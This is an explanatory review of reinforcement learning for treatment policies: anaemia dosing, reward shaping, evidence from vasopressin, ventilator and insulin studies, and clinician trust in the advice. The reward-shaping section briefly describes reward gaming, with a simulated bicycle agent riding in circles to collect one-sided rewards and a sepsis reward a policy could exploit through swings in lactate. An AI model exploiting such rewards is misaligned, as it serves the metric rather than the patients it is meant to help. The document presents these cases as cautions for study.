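Learning time can mean the number of trials a program needs when it experiments on real or simulated patients, the number of training steps it needs on the same records before its policy settles, or the number of patient records it needs to find a good policy.

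In offline learning, the program runs no trials, so extra training steps take only computer time. Suppose the records contain 100 patients like the toy patient, and 8 of the 10 who got the high dose survived. Whether the program needs 20 passes through the records or 60 to reach its estimate of 0.80, the estimate is based on the same ten patients and has a standard error of about 0.13. Advice would ease the shortage of data only if it let the program reach an equally good estimate from fewer patients.

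### Fewer trials on simulated patients

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells. People with kidney failure make too little and become anaemic, so doctors prescribe a manufactured version and adjust the dose based on the patient's haemoglobin. Patients respond very differently to the drug. *Incorporating prior knowledge into Q-learning for drug delivery individualization* (Gaweda, Muezzinoglu and colleagues, 2005) proposed adding medical knowledge to a program that learns the right dose for each patient by trial and error. Muezzinoglu's dissertation, *Approximate dynamic programming for anemia management* (2006), gives the details.

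The program uses the medical knowledge that a larger dose never produces less haemoglobin. If a patient is below the target of 11.5 g/dL and a dose fails to raise her haemoglobin, the program lowers the value of that dose and all smaller ones. If she is above the target and her haemoglobin fails to fall, it lowers the value of that dose and all larger ones. In all other cases, it updates only the value of the dose it gave.

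Suppose the possible doses run from 0 to 60,000 units in steps of 10,000, and 30,000 units fails. Ordinary Q-learning marks down only that dose and might try 20,000 next. With the rule, the program marks down four doses, leaving only the three larger ones to try.

Using fewer trials matters because the program learns on the patient, and a bad trial can leave the patient anaemic for another month. In an earlier simulation in the dissertation, normal responders reached the target range in about 2 months, but poor responders took 8 to 18 months. Plain Q-learning was slower with the poor responders than the hospital's dosing protocol because its first dose was too small for them, and their haemoglobin fell before the program corrected the dose.

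Muezzinoglu tested the rule on 100 normal and 100 poor responders, all of them simulated. The target range was 11 to 12 g/dL.

| | Plain Q-learning | With the dose rule | Hospital protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal responders: average haemoglobin | 12.21 | 11.77 | 11.75 |
| Normal responders: variation over time | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Poor responders: average haemoglobin | 11.44 | 11.46 | 11.56 |
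| Poor responders: variation over time | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The rule brought the normal responders back into range. It hardly changed the average for the poor responders, although Muezzinoglu had expected plain Q-learning to do worst with them. But he reports that poor responders left the target range least often under the rule. The hospital protocol, which does no learning, also kept both averages in range, but with larger swings.

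Muezzinoglu concludes that the rule significantly shortened learning time, and *Using clinical information in goal-oriented learning* (Gaweda, Muezzinoglu and colleagues, 2007) also says that it speeds up learning. This is plausible because the rule stops the program from trying doses that a doctor would rule out. But the dissertation gives figures only for haemoglobin and drug use, not for the number of trials each program needed.

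Plain Q-learning is also a weak baseline. Malof and Gaweda (2011), in *Optimizing drug therapy with reinforcement learning*, switched to fitted Q-iteration and learned doses from past treatment records. In another anaemia study, described in *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, fitted Q-iteration did substantially better than Q-learning and kept 84.1% of patients in the target range, compared with 54.5% under the standard protocol. So a better algorithm can improve results substantially without a special rule about doses.

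### Fewer training steps on the same records

Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used data on 8,860 admissions of real patients from MIMIC-III and divided each admission into ten-minute steps. At each step, the program chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and selected one of four levels of propofol, a sedative. The team trained it with and without a supervised term in the objective, the same kind of term that Wang and colleagues used for prescriptions.

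For ventilation, the supervised program reached 99% accuracy after 20 training episodes, and the unsupervised one after 60. Accuracy here means agreement with clinicians, which the supervised term rewards.

Such short steps also make 99% agreement easy to reach. A patient who spends two days on a ventilator and then comes off has 288 steps and one change. Always leaving the ventilator as it is would match the doctors' decisions at 287 steps, or 99.7%. The two trained programs ended at 99.55% and 99.48% agreement.

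The supervised program had no speed advantage for sedation, which is harder to predict. Both programs took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and both matched the clinicians' choice on 41.5% of doses in the test set. When the supervised program chose a different dose, its errors tended to be smaller (an average squared error of 2.49, against 3.10).

Yu and colleagues conclude that supervision makes much better use of data. Their comparison doesn't show this, because both programs learned from the same admissions. To support the conclusion, they would have to give the supervised program fewer patients and find that it still did as well as the other program.

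### Reward shaping

Clinicians can also speed up learning by telling the program how a patient is doing before the final outcome arrives. In reward shaping, the programmer adds extra rewards along the way. The safest kind starts with a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state looks, and adds the change in it at every step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A doctor's prognosis is a natural choice of potential. The toy patient's chance of survival is 0.80 now, and in four hours it will be 0.90 if she has improved or 0.50 if she has worsened. Without discounting, the program gets an extra reward of 0.10 if she improves and −0.30 if she worsens.

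| Dose | Chance of improving | Average extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −0.10 |
| Low | 70% | −0.02 |
| High | 75% | 0 |

The gaps between the doses are the same as those between the original action values of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80. But the program gets this feedback after four hours, whereas it would take weeks to know whether she survived.

The prognosis may be wrong, so it matters that the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. Over a whole course of treatment, they add up to

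$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the programmer sets the potential to 0 when the course ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. That depends only on how the patient was at the start, so no treatment can raise or lower it. Every action value in a state $s$ falls by the same $\Phi(s)$, and their order stays the same.

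Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless we make further assumptions about the problem.

A one-sided bonus can reward the program more when a patient does worse. Suppose the program gets 1 point for every 1 mmol/L fall in lactate and loses nothing when lactate rises. If a patient's lactate falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, the program gets 2 points. If it falls to 2, climbs back to 4 and falls to 2 again, the program gets 4. Subtracting 1 point for every 1 mmol/L rise would bring the second score down to 2 as well.

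Something similar happened to a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, reports that the program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

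### Which clinical hints have the safe form

Few of the hints that clinicians naturally give are changes in a potential.

| Hint | Does it leave the best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Score every change in a severity score, up or down | Yes, with the right discounting and a potential of 0 at the end |
| Add a bonus when lactate falls | No, because repeated rises and falls earn more |
| Add points for each hour with blood pressure in range | No, because a longer stay can earn more |
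| Subtract points for each hour on a ventilator | No, because it trades time against other outcomes |
| Subtract points for a high dose or a breach of guidelines | No, because it makes some treatments cost more |

The ventilator penalty is common. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier ventilation study that based its reward on a hospital's weaning protocol and included a penalty for every extra hour on the ventilator. Yu's team used a similar reward. Clinicians may well want such a penalty, but it is part of the goal, and the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy for survival will remain the best once the penalty is added.

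Scoring changes in both directions isn't always enough either. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a sepsis reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus a score at each step:

$$-0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0]\;-\;0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}\;-\;2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change since the last step, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula with weights that clinicians chose. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and +2, so one abnormal result cannot outweigh survival.

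That limit also stops the gains and losses from cancelling. If a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, the program loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 at each of the next four steps, the program gains 1.52 points each time, or 6.1 in total. The patient's lactate is back at 2, but the program has a net gain of 4.1 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. A policy could exploit this only if it could make lactate jump, so the practical danger may be small. A potential based on lactate itself would avoid the problem.

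The theorem preserves the program's original goal, even if that goal is a bad one. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, point out that leaving the best policy unchanged is useful only if the original reward already describes ideal care, and they doubt that mortality does. They warn that a bonus for keeping blood pressure between 70 and 80 would encourage a program to push the pressure up directly. Instead, they use the formula for shaping to set a new goal, in which the main reward is the change in a health score, minus a penalty for treatment.

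#### Why shaping adds little to old records

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping a Q-learning program has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to all its initial action values. A shaped program and one initialized this way will choose the same treatments if they go through the same experiences.

Good starting values help a program that experiments, because they affect what it tries next. In hospital records, doctors have already chosen the treatments. If the program goes through the records repeatedly until its estimates settle, the starting values for the recorded treatments have no lasting effect. A dose that no doctor gave in some state keeps its starting value, but $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every dose in that state, so it doesn't indicate which untried dose is better. Shaping may still help when a neural network has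 to generalise from one patient to another, a possibility that Wiewiora leaves open.

### Fewer patient records

Clinical knowledge can reduce the number of records a program needs if it leaves the program fewer things to estimate. Suppose the toy patient's group and a second group each have ten high-dose records, and doctors say the two groups respond to vasopressors in the same way. If the doctors are right, the program can pool the groups, and the standard error of its estimate falls from 0.13 to about 0.09.

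The best evidence that this works in practice comes from Ferstad and colleagues, who studied 281 young people with type 1 diabetes in three trials of remote care. Each patient wore a sensor that measured glucose every five minutes. Clinicians regularly reviewed the past two weeks of readings and sent some patients a message, such as advice to take more insulin before dinner. The researchers wanted a policy for choosing whom to contact and what kind of message to send.

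Two weeks of readings make 4,032 numbers per patient, and the team had only about 94 patients to train on, because it split the 281 into three roughly equal groups for training, choosing between versions and final testing. It tried two ways of reducing the data:

- **Learned variables.** General-purpose algorithms compressed the glucose readings into a few numbers and sorted the messages into clusters by their wording.
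- **Clinician-informed variables.** The team used summaries that diabetes clinicians already rely on, such as the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It sorted messages by whether they dealt with high glucose, low glucose, both or something else.

Policies beat random selection only when clinicians' knowledge informed both the patient variables and the message types. The estimated benefit grew as the patient variables were chosen more selectively, and was largest with the few summaries on the clinic's own dashboard. In the final test, contacting the quarter of patients that the best policy ranked highest raised their time in the healthy range over the next week by an estimated 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.6 to 7.6). Policies built on learned variables prioritized patients whose glucose was already well controlled, the opposite of what the guidelines advise.

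Ferstad and colleagues call their policies "efficient" because the policies make good use of clinicians' time, not because the program learned quickly. The clinic could contact only about a quarter of its patients at each review, so an efficient policy picks those who will benefit most.

Even so, the result suggests that clinicians' knowledge can make up for a lack of records, because it produced a useful policy from too few patients for the learned variables to do the same. However, the policy looks only one week ahead, so the study provides little evidence about treatment over many stages. The team also estimated the benefit partly with a model built on the variables clinicians see, which may have favoured policies built on those same variables.

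The team also did not vary the number of patients. It expects learned variables to improve with more data, but leaves it to future work to find out how much they need. A direct test would train the same algorithm on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 patients, with and without clinicians' input, and compare how well the resulting policies treat new patients. The test would probably have to use a simulator, so that researchers could see the true outcomes. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of treatment policies that did this, so it is still unclear how many fewer patient records an algorithm needs when it has clinicians' input.

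### When the advice is wrong

Using one observation to update several doses reduces the number of trials needed, but if the observation is misleading, the error affects all of those doses. The rule for anaemia assumes that a poor response means the dose was too small, but haemoglobin can also fail to rise because the patient is bleeding or short of iron. The program would then mark down four doses for a failure unrelated to any of them, and try a larger one. Muezzinoglu's program experimented with smaller doses only while haemoglobin was in the target range, so it would probably not return to them until haemoglobin had overshot that range.

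Bad shaping does less lasting damage, at least to a program that can keep experimenting. If doctors give a promising state too low a potential, the program avoids it at first but can eventually correct the error, though this may take a very long time. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high are much safer in predictable environments, so a doctor who is unsure of a prognosis should probably choose the more optimistic value.

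Mistakes about which patients are alike can be permanent. Suppose the two groups that the doctors pooled respond differently, with 90% of one and 60% of the other surviving on the high dose. The program will estimate 75% for both, and more records will only narrow the uncertainty around that figure. The variables on a diabetes dashboard carry the same risk, because a program given only the share of time that glucose is in range cannot learn that two patients with the same share need different messages. A clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the raw readings and checking, as patients accumulate, whether a program trained on those readings does better than one trained on the summary.

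## Do patients do better?

Most of the evidence on whether patients do better with a program's advice comes from old records of patients who never received that advice. A few smaller studies are prospective, meaning that doctors saw the advice and researchers followed their patients.

### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, patients need drugs to keep their blood pressure up. Doctors start with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for the best time in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). They trained the program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on data from 628 other patients at the same hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere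 in the United States.

The program decides every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. Clinical knowledge enters mainly through the reward, which combines death in hospital with lactate, mean arterial pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose, all of which doctors track in patients with shock. The team fixed the weight of each part in advance. In the outside hospitals, the learned rule differed considerably from what doctors did.

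| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The team then checked each hour whether the doctor's decision matched the rule. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Estimates from weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the outside hospitals, but in the 628 California patients the interval for the difference ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could have been better or worse there.

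This is the same kind of evidence as the AI Clinician's low mortality among patients whose doses matched its advice, but Kalimouttou's team did more to test it. One of their checks asks how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. The answer is called the E-value:

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $RR$ is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio fairly well. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, which inverts to 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, as the team reports. So an unrecorded variable could explain the result if it changed both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

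Those are not large numbers. In the example of the 1,000 patients, severity made treatment four times as likely and death without the drug five times as likely. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity, so only factors missing from the records could bias their result. But the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with that source, for example by draining an abscess.

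The results for kidneys also suggest some confounding. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study by an intensive care review site, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant effect on mortality and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule, and the drug might work better with a better starting time, but such a large association is still hard to reconcile with their results.

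Another possible explanation is that patients who start vasopressin early are less ill when they start. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes higher mortality among patients who started it at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and attributes this to how ill they were rather than to the exact timing. One of Kalimouttou's checks provides some evidence against the idea that any early start would look beneficial. A rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition, was not associated with lower mortality.

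The association with the learned rule weakened when the team changed the set-up.

| Version | Odds ratio for death with agreement |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Unit and hospital characteristics added, one dataset | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights in the reward | Not significant |

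The change in the discount factor is less damaging than it looks. A penalty for a death 120 hours away keeps 30% of its full size at a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, but only 0.2% at 0.95, so at 0.95 the program was mostly learning to improve the next day's measurements.

The result with equal weights is more interesting because clinical judgement could make a difference in the choice of weights. If the original weights were well chosen, equal weights should produce a worse rule, which would support the value of clinicians' expertise. But equal weights would also produce a worse rule if the main result depended on a lucky choice of weights. A result that loses significance may also have changed very little.

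Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, is a stronger claim than theirs, but the article also quotes Natalie Achamallah, a director of critical care, who says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

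### VentPilot

VentPilot (Lee and colleagues, October 2026), a system for recommending ventilator settings, uses expertise more explicitly. It learns from recorded treatment and incorporates intensivists' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, discusses the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

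Lee's team used 3,002 of the study's 4,296 adults to develop VentPilot, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for a first test, and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for an outside test. After the team weighted the patients to make the groups comparable, closer agreement with VentPilot's advice was associated with 5.0 more days off the ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Bihorac points out that the larger figure comes from the smaller group. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but this separate estimate is on the scale of the reward and does not directly measure days off the ventilator.

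A system whose advice helps nobody can still appear to add three ventilator-free days. Suppose half the patients have lungs that are easy to ventilate and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are difficult and average 5. Doctors' settings happen to resemble the system's advice for 60% of the easy patients and 40% of the difficult ones. Then the patients whose care resembled the advice average 14 days and the rest average 11. Weighting removes this gap only to the extent that the records show which patients are easy to ventilate.

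Bihorac raises the same possibility, and adds that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. The commentary calls VentPilot promising enough to deserve a clinical evaluation, which Lee's team also want. That evaluation should measure how patients fare when the advice changes what clinicians do. Even if it found a large benefit, comparing VentPilot with usual care would not show whether the intensivists' preferences had produced that benefit, because only one version of the program would be tested.

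Closed-loop ventilators, which adjust their own settings, also give reason for caution about automation in general. In a randomised trial in critically ill adults, they did not increase ventilator-free days compared with conventional ventilation under a protocol. Before a policy learned from records is tried on patients, it can be tested on animals. Yousuf and Li, whose team designed the ventilation reward with clinicians, report on a conference poster that their policy matched or outperformed clinicians in animal tests.

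### The AI Clinician moves towards the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers planned to bring the system to patients in two stages. In the first, XP1, they ran it in "shadow mode" on the records of recent patients in British intensive care, and showed batches of these records, with the names removed, to off-duty intensive care doctors. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a summary of the follow-up study, this stage was meant to work out how to connect the system to live hospital records and to check that its advice was safe for present-day British patients. The safety check matters because the system had learned from American patients, some treated two decades earlier.

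Off-duty doctors can spot a dangerous recommendation without putting patients at risk, but they can't show whether a good recommendation helps, because the patient has already received a different treatment.

In the second stage, XP2, the system was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units in London. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists an observational study with a planned enrolment of 64, scheduled to run from February to June 2023. The entry was last updated on the day the study was due to start, and its status is "unknown". A search found no published results. The reason may be ordinary, such as delays in connecting the software, so the lack of results is not evidence that the system failed.

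Even if completed, XP2 would have provided little evidence about survival. An observational study does not assign patients to treatment with or without the advice, and 64 participants are far too few to detect a plausible difference in deaths. The study could have shown whether the system works on a live ward and how doctors respond to its advice.

### Insulin dosing

Researchers have got further with insulin. A hospital patient's glucose responds within hours, doctors measure it several times a day, and they can correct most doses that turn out slightly wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built their system from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in two parts:

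1. A patient model learns to predict how a patient's glucose will respond to treatment.
2. A policy model practises on the patient model, looking for doses that keep glucose in the target range. While it practises, it also learns to match the doses that clinicians gave, which keeps it within a reasonable range.

Training the policy model this way is supervised reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from clinicians' expertise by imitating them. The team then had 15 doctors and the program recommend doses for 40 past patients, and compared the recommendations with those of an expert panel. The program's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. On average, the program was closer to the panel than the junior and intermediate doctors were, but not as close as the senior doctors. The comparison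 measures agreement with experts, not whether patients did better.

The team also tried the program on 16 patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). The trial had no comparison group, which is a serious weakness because people admitted for poorly controlled diabetes usually improve under ordinary hospital care.

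A fall in glucose like the one in the 16 patients can happen without a program. In a later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients in three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses set by a program or by senior doctors. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the past few months, averaged 9.0% when patients in the doctors' group arrived. By the standard conversion, that corresponds to an average glucose of about 11.8 mmol/L. During the trial, their glucose averaged 8.0 mmol/L.

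Ying's program is very probably a version of the earlier one, since the two teams share several members and the later paper describes the same development steps, including a proof-of-concept trial. Each morning for five days, the program recommended the next day's insulin dose. Doctors reviewed the doses on their rounds and accepted 752 of 760 recommendations.

Patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which met the criterion the team had set before the trial for calling the program "noninferior". But the interval also includes zero, so the program may have been no better than the doctors, or slightly worse. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia. The program's patients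 received less insulin, but the difference disappeared when the team adjusted for patients' starting doses.

This is the best evidence so far that a program of this kind can do about as well as experienced specialists. The test was demanding because the doctors in the comparison group had each practised for more than ten years. They also co-authored the study and knew which patients were theirs, though it's hard to see how they could have influenced the sensors that measured the main outcome. Five days of glucose readings cannot show whether patients avoid diabetes complications years later.

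Other trials of insulin algorithms provide less evidence about reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials including Ying's, warns that "AI-assisted" covers everything from decision support to automated insulin delivery. UVA School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (March 2026) reported encouraging results from a 16-week randomised trial of an algorithm that adjusts long-acting insulin using continuous glucose readings. The school does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning, and the researchers want longer trials with more participants.

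Veeva's *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin Dosing Decision Support System* describes a registered trial in outpatients. One group gets doses from an algorithm along with remote monitoring and guidance, while the other gets standard education and routine adjustments. If the first group does better, the reason could be the algorithm's doses or the extra attention.

Clinical Trials Arena reports on a randomised trial of AI that aimed to improve physicians' compliance with a standard protocol for the first hours of sepsis. Some of the 66 physicians got feedback from a language model, in near real time, on whether they were following the protocol. The model did not choose doses of fluid or vasopressor, and better compliance doesn't necessarily mean that more patients survive.

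### A trial that could isolate the expertise

The comparisons behind these results differ a good deal, and so does the doctors' power to reject the advice.

| Study | Comparison | Could doctors reject the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin rule | Care that matched the rule with care that did not | Treating doctors never saw it |
| VentPilot | Care that resembled the advice with care that did not | Treating doctors never saw it |
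| AI Clinician, XP1 | Advice reviewed by off-duty doctors | It could not affect treatment |
| AI Clinician, XP2 | No assigned comparison group | Probably, since the study did not assign treatment |
| Insulin, 16 patients | The same patients before and after | Probably, if doctors reviewed doses as in the later trial |
| Insulin, 149 patients | Program and reviewing doctors with senior doctors | Yes, and they rejected 8 of 760 doses |

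None of these studies compares the same program with and without clinicians' input. In Ying's trial, an algorithm, imitation of past doctors and review by current ones all shaped the doses, so the result reflects their combined effect.

To separate the effect of the clinicians' expertise from that of the algorithm, investigators could randomise patients to three groups. In the first, doctors treat as usual. In the second, they also see advice from a program trained on outcomes alone. In the third, they see advice from the same program, trained on the same records but with the clinicians' reward or imitation penalty added. Doctors in both program groups see the same screen, can reject any dose, and don't know which version they are using. Comparing the third group with the second would measure the effect of the expertise, and comparing the second with the first would measure the effect of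 the algorithm.

Few hospitals would agree to run a program that might recommend leaving the sickest patients untreated, so both versions would need the same safety limits. Because limits on doses also come from clinical expertise, the trial would measure only what the clinicians' other input adds to these limits. That may be much less than clinicians' input adds to a program without limits.

The difference narrows further because doctors can reject the advice. For the toy patient, the outcomes-only program recommends the high dose and the version with an imitation penalty recommends the low one. If doctors replace nine out of ten high doses with low ones, patients in the two groups get almost the same treatment despite the different advice. The small difference in outcomes would be a fair answer for a hospital deciding which version to buy, but researchers who want to know which policy is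 better should also record each program's original recommendations.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of patients with septic shock died under one version and 38% under the other, investigators would need about 9,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

They could use far fewer patients by running both programs silently on every patient and randomising a patient only when the programs first disagree. Waiting until then loses nothing, because the programs give identical advice up to that point. The patient would then stay with her assigned program, because the aim is to compare whole courses of treatment. If the programs disagree at some point for only one patient in five, a difference in death rate of 2 percentage points among all patients is a difference of 10 points among those patients. Again assuming a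 40% death rate under the worse program, the trial would need to randomise about 350 patients per group, which means running the programs on roughly 3,500 patients in all.

To test what the doctor's review contributes, a trial would need another group in which the program's doses are given without review unless they break a safety limit. Such a group is hard to imagine for vasopressors, but closed-loop systems already deliver insulin automatically. In Ying's trial, doctors changed only eight doses, about one in a hundred, so average glucose would probably be nearly the same without their review. Researchers would therefore need to look closely at the doses doctors changed, because one of those eight, if given unchanged, might have sent a patient's glucose dangerously low.

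## Do clinicians trust the advice, and do they reject it when it is wrong?

The doctors in Ying's insulin trial accepted almost every dose the program recommended. This may reflect trust, but doctors who had stopped checking the doses would have accepted at least as many.

Studies of trust measure three things. *Stated confidence* is how confident doctors say they are in the advice, or in their own decision after seeing it. *Agreement* is how often doctors do what the program recommends, or how far their decisions move towards it. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three doctors respond differently.

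| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Accepts only the right advice | 80 | 0 | 80% |

Two of these doctors have the same rate of agreement, but one accepts 16 wrong recommendations and the other accepts none. All three might say they feel confident.

To measure whether clinicians rely on advice appropriately, researchers must know which advice is wrong. When a trained policy recommends a dose of vasopressor, usually nobody knows whether the dose is right, so researchers who use a real policy can measure clinicians' confidence and agreement but little else. Others write the advice themselves and make some of it wrong on purpose. They can then measure whether clinicians reject the wrong advice, but only for the errors they thought to include.

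### Taking part of the advice

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Venkatesh Sivaraman's team built a replica of the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician decided on fluids and vasopressors for four real patients. They had no advice for the first patient and only a recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the program classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart comparing five treatments by their estimated value and by how often past doctors had chosen them. The team picked moments when the program disagreed with what most doctors had done.

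Clinicians said the advice did more for their confidence when it came with an explanation. On a seven-point scale, they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher with the chart of measurements than with the recommendation alone. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, though, so some of the rise may have come from getting used to the program. Their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly, and they found the cases harder with the chart of five treatments than with no advice.

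Clinicians chose the same combination as the program about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw. They had done so 33% of the time without advice, so most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway.

The clinicians explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Seven ignored the advice throughout. Three took or rejected each recommendation whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The other twelve accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others, which the team calls negotiation. One thought a small dose of norepinephrine was reasonable, but wanted to give fluids first and start the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work. These twelve rated the advice more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 out of 7, against 2.8).

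Sivaraman's team considers negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. A doctor who negotiates follows the parts of the advice that seem sound and decides the rest from what she knows about the patient. But negotiation makes the policy harder to evaluate. A policy's estimated value applies to the treatment it recommends, so if a doctor gives the recommended drug four hours late and adds fluid, the estimate no longer applies to the treatment the patient is getting.

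In the same study, clinicians matched the senior doctors' majority choice in 50% of decisions with advice, compared with 63% without it. They departed from that majority in 36 decisions, and fully matched the program in only six of those. The advice may have led them to depart from the usual treatment without adopting the recommended one, although the differences were not statistically significant.

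Some of their reasons for rejecting advice support the case for involving clinicians earlier. Eleven wanted to examine the patient or use bedside ultrasound, and three mentioned the patient's general appearance, which is missing from the records of the hypothetical ward with the clammy patients. Eight expected the program to follow sepsis guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. One clinician compared a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That number came from how the AI Clinician's designers had divided doses into levels. A doctor who reviewed the list of possible actions before training would probably have objected to that dose.

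### Colleagues' doses and a program's doses

If doctors trust advice because it contains clinical expertise, showing them what other doctors did should influence them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared the influence of other doctors' doses with that of AI recommendations. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for a series of patients on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the range of doses that doctors in MIMIC-III had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with the five measurements behind it. The AI's recommendations came from the trained policy, so the team measured how far doses moved but could not tell whether they had improved.

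| Extra information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | No |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Yes |

The changes are differences in either direction from what doctors prescribed for the same patients with no extra information. Adding the explanation did not increase the effect of the recommendation.

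The experiment doesn't show that doctors trust a program more than they trust their colleagues. Other doctors' doses were linked to a change more than three quarters as large as the AI recommendation's, and the team does not report a direct test of the difference. The two were also displayed differently, with colleagues' doses shown as a spread and the program's as a single number. Colleagues' doses may also have been closer to what the doctors would have prescribed anyway, which would leave less room for change. The vasopressor result is less secure than the fluid result. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (2022), an earlier abstract by the same group on the experiment, reported a significant effect of AI advice on fluid but none on vasopressor.

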